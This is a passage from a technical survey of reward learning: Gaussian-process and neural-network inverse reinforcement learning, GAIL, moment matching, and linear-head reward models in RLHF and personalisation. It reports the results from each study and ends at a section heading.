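This is high when small changes to the actions would not raise the total reward (g is near zero) and would lower it sharply (H is strongly negative). The calculation uses only the area around the demonstration, so it also works for a driver who takes every bend perfectly on a needlessly long route. The features must have derivatives, so they cannot contain jumps.

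Levine and Koltun compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process inside the same algorithm. The true reward had a peak surrounded by four pits. In a navigation task, the features were a grid of 25 evenly spaced bumps, which could express this reward well, and the linear version needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process. When the only features were the coordinates of a robot arm's tip, the Gaussian process learned the reward and the linear version failed. The algorithm can also combine the two by adding a weighted sum of features to the Gaussian process.

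In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) made the computation manageable in a different way. For finite state spaces they posed the problem as a convex quadratic program, and for large or infinite ones they used a Gaussian process with graphs of the expert's preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) keeps a small set of supporting states, much like GPIRL's inducing points, but uses the Gaussian process to model a function from which it computes both values and rewards.

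### When similar features do not mean similar rewards

All of these methods still depend on hand-chosen features. The kernel compares states by their features, so it generalises badly if states with similar features have different rewards.

In a benchmark called Binary World, each cell is red or blue, and the features are the colours of the nine cells in a three-by-three neighbourhood. The reward is 1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise. Changing one red cell to blue can therefore turn the best reward into the worst, while two neighbourhoods that differ in eight of their nine cells can both have a reward of 1. Relevance weights cannot fix this, because all nine cells matter equally. A designer who thought of counting the blue cells could fix it, and the reward would be linear in two indicator features, one for "four blue" and one for "five blue".

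In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) tried to learn such features by chaining two Gaussian processes. The first turns the given features into a few new ones, and the second turns those into a reward. In Binary World, states with the same reward formed clusters in the new features, although they had been mixed with other states in the original ones. Both this method and GPIRL did well on the training grid, but the deep version did much better on new grids. Averaging over the unknown features as well as the rewards is intractable, so the deep version needs its own approximation.

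### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Researchers have also used Gaussian processes to learn rewards from people's choices between two trajectories. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot's only features were the speed and angle of its shots. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme of both, so it can't be highest at a target in the middle.

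Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person. People then rated the robot's best shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The predictions were tested on only five questions per person, but the differences in ratings are large. With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear reward, so it needed well-chosen questions to do better with so few answers. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Bıyık and colleagues still had to design the features, and they note that having many features makes the computation heavy.

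### Recent kernel methods

In 2025 and 2026, researchers brought kernels back to feature matching. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) studies very large populations of agents, such as drivers whose route choices create the traffic they all face. It uses a kernel without a Gaussian process's probability distribution over rewards. The reward is linear in the kernel's possibly infinitely many features, so a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations still has the same value as the expert's policy under every reward the kernel can express.

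With the exponential kernel, this condition is demanding. If all states have different features, a policy matches exactly only if it visits every state as often as the expert does, as with one indicator per state. Anahtarci and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's feature expectations exactly, and leave the effect of limited data to future work. In a traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another, the policy recovered by the kernel method had less than a tenth of the error of the policy recovered using a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. A linear reward was bound to fit poorly in this task, as in Objectworld. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* also has a kernel version, which contains its linear model as a special case.

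Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use a Gaussian process to learn what people want from assistive robots. A person compares each new robot setting with the previous one, and the algorithm learns a reward over measured effects on the person. To keep the calculation small, they approximate the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of randomly generated wave-shaped features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights, so the computation is again that of a linear reward.

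The researchers have tested the method only on simulated users. With eight measured effects, it took about 413 comparisons to predict 90% of choices correctly, which would take a person nearly 14 hours at two minutes each. A linear reward on the effects themselves levelled off below that accuracy. The simulated users' rewards came from a Gaussian process with the same kind of kernel as the method's, which favours the method. But after 1,000 comparisons, the error was between 6% and 8% for three other kinds of reward too.

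Park and Collins also varied which effects the learner could measure. Leaving out effects that mattered to the user sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. They advise keeping any measurement that is moderately likely to matter, but not adding measurements indiscriminately.

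## What changed when neural networks learned the features?

Boosting, feature construction and Gaussian processes combine measurements that somebody has already chosen, while a neural network can compute new ones. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights in every layer.

### The same error signal

Maximum entropy needs very little change to train such a network. Let n_E(s) be the expert's average number of visits to state s, and n(s) the number the model predicts. The average log probability of a demonstration is Σ n_E(s)r(s) − ln Z, and its derivative with respect to the reward of a single state is n_E(s) − n(s). If the rewards depend on parameters θ, the chain rule gives

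gradient = Σₛ (n_E(s) − n(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂w is f(s), and the sum is the difference in feature counts. For a network, backpropagation computes ∂r(s)/∂θ layer by layer. The difference in visits comes from the same planning calculation in both cases, whatever the network's architecture.

Suppose again that police are nearby 20% of the time and the expert drives fast except when they are. An untrained model drives fast half the time, whether or not police are nearby. The hidden unit in the last column computes max(0, fast + near police − 1).

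| State | Expert's share of time | Model's share | Difference | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Fast, no police | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Slow, near police | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Fast, near police | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |

With only the two original features, the gradient is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the weight on "fast" and zero for the weight on "near police", so the first update raises the reward for speeding everywhere. The hidden unit's weight has a gradient of −0.1, so the network's first update also adds a penalty for speeding near the police. The coefficients inside the unit have gradients too, so training can turn a less suitable unit into this one, though this isn't guaranteed.

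Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner derived this gradient in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects from the previous section. Their network had two hidden layers, and 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. Linear maximum entropy could not capture the reward. GPIRL, the Gaussian process method, learned a good reward from a few demonstrations, and the network needed more demonstrations to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more as the number of irrelevant colours grew.

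The order changed on Binary World, where the reward depends on how many of nine neighbouring cells are blue. The network learned this rule, while GPIRL did poorly on neighbourhoods it had not seen. Choi and Kim's conjunctions did badly too. The reward can be expressed with 252 conjunctions, one for each neighbourhood with exactly four or five blue cells, but that is far too many to find one at a time. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number needed at 512, one for each possible neighbourhood.

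In a further test, the researchers removed the hand-made features and gave the network only the identity of the object, if any, in each cell, so it had to learn the spatial relationships itself. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with the original features. It could not have done better, since the true reward was computed from those features. The tests used small artificial grids, and each update still required solving a planning problem with known transition probabilities.

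### Dishes and almonds

A robot arm handling fragile objects has no such list of states and probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact sum over paths with an estimate from sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ average of exp(−c(ξ))/q(ξ),

where c(ξ) is the trajectory's total cost and q(ξ) is the probability density with which the robot produced it. The estimate is good only if the samples include the low-cost trajectories, and nobody knows which those are until the cost has been learned. The algorithm therefore alternates. It improves the robot's policy a little under the current cost, adds the new trajectories to the samples, and updates the cost so that demonstrations become cheaper relative to the samples.

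Many wrong cost functions can fit 25 demonstrations when the cost is flexible, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One penalizes abrupt changes in the cost along a trajectory. The other penalizes a cost that doesn't fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks that end at a goal. These penalties supply some of the structure that a designer's features used to provide.

They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. For each task, a person gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm by hand. On the first task, a cost that the researchers had written by hand made the robot crack a plate. The earlier method in the table also learned from samples, but did not adapt them to the cost.

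| Task and form of cost | Earlier method | Policy learned along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic | 0% | 0% | – |

The quadratic cost was linear in its coefficients, but it included squares and products of the robot's measurements. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence for the network than the failure of a plain weighted sum of those measurements would have been, although the evidence comes from a single task.

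The learned costs still relied on prepared inputs. In the dish task, the cost received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target. In the pouring task, a separate network first learned to compress camera images into a few feature points, without using any information about the cost. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but failed because too many costs fitted the demonstrations.

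The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters for anyone who wants a reward that transfers. The learned pouring cost explained behaviour near the demonstrations but worked poorly for new cup positions. Finn and colleagues suggest that users can keep the policy and discard the cost on such tasks.

### Linear costs as a special case

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why an imitator should learn a cost at all. Let x_π(s, a) be the learner's occupancy measure and x_E(s, a) the expert's. They proved that learning a cost from a convex class C by maximum causal entropy, then planning with it, produces the policy that minimises

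max over c in C of Σ (x_π(s, a) − x_E(s, a)) c(s, a) − H(π).

The first term is how much worse than the expert the learner looks under the least favourable cost in the class. The choice of class determines what the learner has to match:

- If C contains every w·f with ‖w‖ at most 1, the maximum is ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, the distance that Abbeel and Ng minimise.
- If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the maximum is the learner's largest excess on any one feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game.
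- If C contains every function of state and action, any difference in occupancy can make the maximum as large as we like, so the learner must match the expert's whole occupancy measure.

An earlier section described a learner that sped past every patrol but matched the expert's averages for "fast" and "near police". Every linear cost function in those features therefore assigns both the same average cost. An unrestricted class of cost functions includes one that penalizes speeding near the police, which distinguishes them because the learner does this 20% of the time and the expert never does.

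The unrestricted class is linear, with one indicator for each state-action pair, and it has the same problem as a table. A few demonstrations miss most pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, allows any negative cost but adds a penalty that depends on the expert's data. A neural network, called the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner then updates its policy to reduce its expected total of log D(s, a). In theory, repeating these two steps minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

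Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with the two linear classes on simulated control tasks. For the linear classes, they used methods from *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016). All three methods trained the same kind of policy network, using the same amount of interaction with the simulated environment. Each demonstration was a sample of about 50 steps.

| Task (demonstrations) | Random policy | Abbeel and Ng's class | Syed and Schapire's class | GAIL | Expert |
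|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 19 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (25) | −282 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant (25) | −70 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Linear cost functions were good enough for balancing a pole and for controlling a one-legged hopper, but on the four-legged Ant they did far worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to cost classes that don't contain a good explanation of the expert's behavior, which they say is common unless someone designs the features very carefully. Their method, GAIL, used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about 75 million steps for the humanoid.

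*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) builds on this result by using the occupancy-matching form of GAIL in a study of imitation among several agents.

### What the designer gives up

When a neural network learns the features, the designer no longer has to guess in advance that speeding near police matters. But the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's reward unchanged, so swapping them in a best set of weights gives another that fits equally well. If the problem were convex, the average of the two sets would fit equally well too. But the two units are identical in that average, so the network can do no more with them than it could with one.

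Known features still made it possible to pose imitation as a single convex problem over occupancy measures, with no repeated planning. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022) do this in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* and prove high-probability bounds on the quality of the resulting policy.

The learner also no longer has a fixed set of quantities to match. If the network's last layer is a weighted sum and training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the model and the expert agree on the average of every learned feature. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features training produced. Their bound on the number of demonstrations does not carry over directly, because it assumes somebody chose the features before seeing the data.

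Neural networks also made the weights hard to interpret. The Pittsburgh taxi model had 22 basic weights, each attached to a feature such as a left turn, while the networks in Finn and colleagues' simulated tasks had 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. GAIL may not leave an informative cost to interpret. If the learner matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every action has the same cost.

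### Feature matching under another name

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts the old and new methods in one framework. A moment is the expected value of some function of the expert's behaviour, so feature expectations are moments. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum-margin planning, LEARCH, maximum entropy and GAIL all match moments of the reward. Suppose the true reward belongs to a class of functions, and the learner's average per step is within ε of the expert's for every function in the class. Then the learner's total reward over T steps is within εT of the expert's. This is Abbeel and Ng's argument without the requirement that the reward be linear.

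Behavioural cloning, which predicts the expert's action in each state the expert visited, has a weaker guarantee. Suppose one wrong move at the start of a 100-step task sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses 1 per step. A learner that makes this mistake 10% of the time has an average error of only 0.001 over the expert's 100 states, but it loses about 10 in total. With an average error of ε over T steps, the loss can grow with εT² instead of εT. Matching reward moments avoids this because the learner acts in the environment, so its training includes the states its mistakes lead to.

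Reward matching gives the better guarantee but requires a harder search. If three actions are available at each of ten steps and every choice leads to a new state, it has to search 59,049 action sequences, whereas choosing an action separately at each step of the expert's path involves only 30 options.

One of the paper's algorithms, AdRIL, replaces GAIL's discriminator network with a kernel, so the best reward can be computed directly as closeness to the expert's data minus closeness to the learner's. AdRIL outperformed GAIL in every environment tested. Behavioural cloning also solved those tasks given enough data, so they were not very demanding.

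Jain and colleagues returned to matching feature totals in their successor-feature method, introduced earlier. They used 128 features computed by a neural network, and no discriminator. They tried six kinds of feature, and the table below gives the average score for each across their ten tasks, out of a possible 1,000.

| Features | Average score |
|---|---|
| Forward dynamics: help predict the next state from the current one and the action | 810 |
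| Adversarial: separate the learner's states from the expert's | 731 |
| Autoencoder: allow a network to reconstruct the state | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics: reveal which action led from one state to the next | 555 |
| Random: an untrained network | 553 |
| Hilbert: measure how many steps apart two states are | 534 |

The best adversarial competitor, a relative of GAIL called GAIfO, averaged 676. Three of the six ways of learning features would have lost to GAIfO, so the method's lead depends on which one it uses. The designer no longer lists features but still has to choose what they should be good at predicting. The researchers made that choice after comparing results on the same ten tasks.

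The simpler training made the method less dependent on a strong reinforcement learning algorithm. With a weaker one, its average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562. But like GAIL, the method leaves no reward to reuse, because its reward weights are the gap between the expert's and the learner's feature totals, which shrinks to zero as the learner matches the expert.

Other work from 2026 uses learned features to prepare for rewards that nobody has specified yet. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links the linear reward and its feature expectations to successor features, which let an agent reuse what it learned on one task when only the reward weights change. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), a network first learns an embedding φ(s), for example with an autoencoder. A second network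 then uses recorded data to learn the expected feature totals of a family of policies, one for each weight vector z. The agent therefore already has a policy when it is given a task with reward φ(s)·z.

In theory, that policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features. The guarantee does not cover a penalty for speeding near the police if no such sum can express it. The same limit applied when a designer left out the product of the two features.

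## Is a linear head over a learned embedding the same method?

Good answers, like good driving, are hard to define, so developers of language models also learn rewards from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model usually ends in a linear head, so its score is a weighted sum of features. While those features stay fixed, learning the weights works much as it does with hand-chosen features. The two methods differ in what the features mean and in how a policy uses the finished reward.

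### From an answer to a number

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. The network reads the prompt and the answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each one. An ordinary language model multiplies the last vector by a large matrix to score every token that could come next. A reward model multiplies it by a single list of weights to get one number,

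r(y) = w·φ(y),

where φ(y) is the embedding of the answer y, read after its prompt. The software library in *reward-lens* (2026) analyses reward models along the direction w, because w turns the network's internal vectors into a reward. One of the models it examines, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has an embedding with 4,096 entries.

### A comparison is a choice between two routes

Suppose someone shows the commuter only routes A and B and asks which is better. Under the true weights, A has a reward of −12.5 and B has −13.5. The maximum-entropy model makes each option's probability proportional to exp(reward), so

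P(A preferred to B) = exp(−12.5) / (exp(−12.5) + exp(−13.5)) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73.

Leaving out route C doesn't change how A compares with B. With all three routes available, the model gave A 63% and B 23%. A therefore had 73% of their combined 86%, the same share as when C is left out.

Under the Bradley–Terry model (1952), the probability of the observed choice between two answers is 1/(1 + exp(−w·Δ)), where Δ is the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the other. Training a reward model means minimising the negative log of this probability, ln(1 + exp(−w·Δ)), over all the comparisons.

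The weight update is also the same as before. If the commuter chooses A, Δ is (8, −4, −2), and the update moves the weights in the direction

(1 − 0.73) × (8, −4, −2) = (2.15, −1.08, −0.54).

This equals the features of the chosen route minus the model's average features over the two routes.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the Plackett–Luce model to derive methods for learning from comparisons and from demonstrations. In this model, a person picks the best of several options, then the best of the rest, and so on. A comparison ranks two options, while a demonstration reveals only the first choice among all possible paths. Learning from demonstrations therefore requires a sum over all paths, whereas learning from a comparison requires only two scores and no planning. The number of possible paths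 also appears in Zhu and colleagues' error bound for demonstrations, and it can be far larger than the number of features.

People sometimes rank several answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained by RLHF, treated such pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges, but that once there is enough data, fitting each ranking as a whole is more accurate from the same rankings.

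### Convex while the embedding is frozen

The loss ln(1 + exp(−w·Δ)) is the log of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so it is convex by the earlier proof. If p is the predicted probability of the choice, the curvature of the loss in a direction u is p(1 − p)(u·Δ)², which is never negative and is zero when u·Δ is zero. Anything in the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels out of Δ, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot show whether one prompt's answers are better than another's.

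If training also changes the embedding, the loss is no longer convex. Suppose the reward gap between two answers is w times v, where w is a weight in the head and v is a parameter of the network. Setting both to 2 gives a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.02, and so does setting both to −2. Averaging the two settings gives w = v = 0, where the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

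Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps many candidate rewards instead of one, used to require solving a planning problem for each candidate. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put the cost for an Atari video game at more than ten hours of training per candidate. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses a linear head and ranked demonstrations instead:

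1. Train a network to turn each state of the game into an embedding of 64 numbers, then freeze it.
2. Add up the embeddings along each demonstration and store the totals.
3. Propose new weights, use the totals to compute how probable they make the rankings, and accept or reject the proposal accordingly. Repeat.

Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but when only the linear head changes, each proposal needs 12 dot products, one per demonstration. If the whole network could change and every demonstration had 1,000 frames, each proposal would require 12,000 passes through the network. Changing only the head, a laptop produced 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes.

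Because a policy's value is w·μ(π), evaluating it takes little compute. The researchers estimate the policy's feature expectations μ(π) once, and one matrix multiplication gives its value under all the candidate weight vectors w. They can then use the fifth percentile of these values as a cautious estimate.

In five games, they trained agents on the average of the candidate rewards, without access to the scores. T-REX in the table learns a single neural network reward from the same rankings. GAIL cannot use rankings, so it received ten demonstrations comparable to the best ranked one.

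| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game and beat T-REX in three of the five. The rankings came from the true scores, so they contained no human error. Comparisons are not always better data than demonstrations. On small grids where planning was easy, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations.

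### Accurate weights and a poor policy

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and an embedding of d numbers, the estimated weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The norm on the left is the root mean square of (ŵ − w)·Δ over the pairs in the data, so errors in directions that no comparison tested don't count. An embedding of 4,096 numbers needs about 64 times as many comparisons as one of 64 numbers for the same bound.

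The constant C grows quickly with the largest possible reward gap, because comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain provide little information. The factor p(1 − p) in the curvature is 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. For a nonlinear reward, the bound contains an extra term that does not shrink with more comparisons.

Even with a linear reward, a small error in this norm does not guarantee a good policy. The paper's counterexample has four options and effectively two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

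| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between options 1 and 2. The other is between options 2 and 3, and option 2 wins it with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximizes the estimated reward picks option 1 or 2 instead of 4, losing at least 1. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 cannot correct this, because both have the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

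A pessimistic policy scores each option by its worst reward among all the weights within the error bound. That set very probably contains the true weights, and if it does, options 1 and 2 score no higher than −0.9 and −1. There is plenty of data on the second weight, so with enough comparisons option 4 scores close to 0.1 and the policy chooses it. With fewer, the policy may choose option 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons were consistent with this.

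As in Lavaland, worst-case scoring needs a reference point (here option 3) and does not make up for missing features. It is also hard to compute for a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's training penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, serves a similar purpose.

### One embedding, many people

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a reward model trained on everyone's choices will favour the first and disappoint 49% of people every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a separate set of weights for each person h:

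r_h(y) = w_h·φ(y).

Training learns the features and every rater's weights together, so the data must identify which rater made each choice. Fitting w_h for a new user is a convex problem because the features stay frozen.

A test of this idea used invented raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. The model, built on the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B, never received the properties and had to learn 32 features from the raters' choices. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two much larger language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

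The invented raters had the kind of preferences that the design can represent. In a more realistic test that used publicly available reward models in place of groups of people, the personal weights matched or beat a single shared reward in most cases.

Barreto and colleagues also prove an error bound in which more comparisons from the same raters cannot remove the error from having too few raters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater.

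*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. It learns a few basis rewards, each with its own linear head, and describes each person by a weighted average of them, so a new person needs only a few weights instead of 4,096. On PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries, the paper reports 71.0% accuracy, against 62.5% for one shared linear head, with fewer than four comparisons per person.

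That result is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code formatted each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. The LoRe team told them privately that this bug had affected the published accuracies. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed it, the released code's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, about the same as the original reward model's.

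Their own method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, it predicted choices 3.0 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Setting all the personal parts to zero changed the accuracy by only 0.07 points, which is within the noise. For new users, adding a personal part never helped, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

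The method could find personal preferences when they were strong. In artificial data with planted preferences, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points more accurately than somebody else's weights did. With two opposing groups planted in the PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between people may be weaker than the planted ones, or may not be linear in the embedding.

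*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) is more optimistic, citing evidence, including LoRe, that a few hidden factors explain much of the variation in people's preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also build personal rewards from shared components.

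The signs of the weights matter, as they did in Syed and Schapire's game. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so with one basis reward it cannot represent two people with opposite tastes. On the artificial data, LoRe scored 51% with one basis reward, while Eldagla and colleagues' method, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. With two basis rewards, one of which can be the negative of the other, LoRe also scored 89%.

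### Named attributes, probes and sparse features

A designer can still choose the features by giving each named attribute its own reward model, an approach Bose and colleagues describe as multi-objective alignment. One reward might favour detail and another brevity, and the user's weights set the balance. Developers can train one language model for each attribute and combine them when a user asks a question, so they don't have to train a new model for every set of weights. PersonalLLM, a dataset for testing personalisation, simulates users by weighting ten existing reward models.

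Like any additive reward, these sums let a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. If accuracy and clarity have equal weights, an answer that scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity ties with one that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.09 and 0.25, so the clear but inaccurate answer loses.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a product of this kind in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking each claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes, small models that detect a concept from a network's internal vectors. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The language model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and another pair of probes estimates whether a retraction or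 correction succeeded. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from corrections that fixed a claim, and 35 from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote it, which improved what followed. This version also generated 32 corrections for each claim and used the probes to select the best. Much of the benefit didn't require training with the new reward, since the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and corrections. The probes were about 90 times cheaper per correction than the larger model with web search.

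These probes compute each token's attention weight from the text itself, so they are not plain weighted sums of one embedding. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) is closer to the classic form. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding using a large pool of features, each intended to represent one recognisable thing, with only a few active at once. The method freezes these features and trains a linear head on people's preferences, so every score breaks down into contributions from individual features. Unlike multi-objective alignment, it doesn't need separate ratings for each attribute.

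### What do the features mean?

A weight on the 1,207th entry of a learned embedding is harder to interpret than a weight of −2 on local miles, because the entry has no agreed meaning. Part of the reason is that the same reward can be written with different features and different weights. The commuter's weights on motorway and local miles are −1 and −2. If we describe a route instead by total miles and by motorway miles minus local miles, weights of −1.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same reward. A designer chooses between these descriptions by naming the features, but in a learned embedding the choice is an arbitrary result of training. Eldagla and colleagues show that an invertible transformation can change all of their basis rewards without changing anybody's preferences, so they interpret only the combined weights.

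Comparing combined weights can also mislead. On Community Alignment, the shared weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the original head's weights, yet the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75. This can happen when the entries of an embedding are strongly correlated, so comparing the scores is safer.

Sparse features are one reply to this objection. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for safety-related features inside an existing reward model and keeps those rated most relevant. But it is not always clear what a feature represents. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature that responds clearly to mathematical symbols. Another responds to words such as "think" and "formula" but also to common function words, and the paper calls its interpretation only suggestive. The paper does not claim that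 either feature causes reasoning.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the direction computed for a concept can depend on which model writes the examples. They had two language models write contrasting pairs of answers for six concepts, using identical prompts, and computed a direction for each concept from each model's examples. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, although both sets of examples looked correct. Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had similarities of at least 0.85. A reward model could therefore appear to reward repetition when tested with one set of examples and penalize it when tested with the other.

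### What the embedding leaves out

If two answers have the same embedding, every linear head gives them the same reward. The earlier bound on the loss caused by missing features applies here too.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They trained a reward model on all the raters' choices without distinguishing between raters, froze its features, and fitted a new linear head for each new user. The new heads predicted no better than the shared one, probably because the shared training did little to preserve the features that raters disagree about, which are the ones a personal reward needs. For example, when some raters like long answers and others dislike them, their choices cancel out, so keeping length as a feature does little to improve the shared model's predictions.

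Brown and colleagues feared a similar problem, that their 66 comparisons might not teach a network everything that matters in a game. So they also trained the embedding to predict the agent's actions, the next state and the time between two states, and to reconstruct the screen. Combining these tasks with the comparisons worked better than using either alone.

The usual reply is that a large language model has already learned most of the relevant features. Prasad and colleagues note that a model's internal vectors often track a concept that the model cannot describe accurately, and that a simple probe has fewer ways than a large reward model to fit the labels for the wrong reasons. The planted preferences in PRISM support this reply less than they seem to, because Eldagla and colleagues planted them along directions within the embedding. The test therefore could not detect a preference that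 the embedding doesn't record.

A designer who suspects that a feature is missing can add one by hand, such as a score for safety or factuality. Barreto and colleagues list this as an advantage of the linear form. In robotics, Merker and colleagues likewise allow features to come from a designer, a trained network or a language model.

### When the embedding moves

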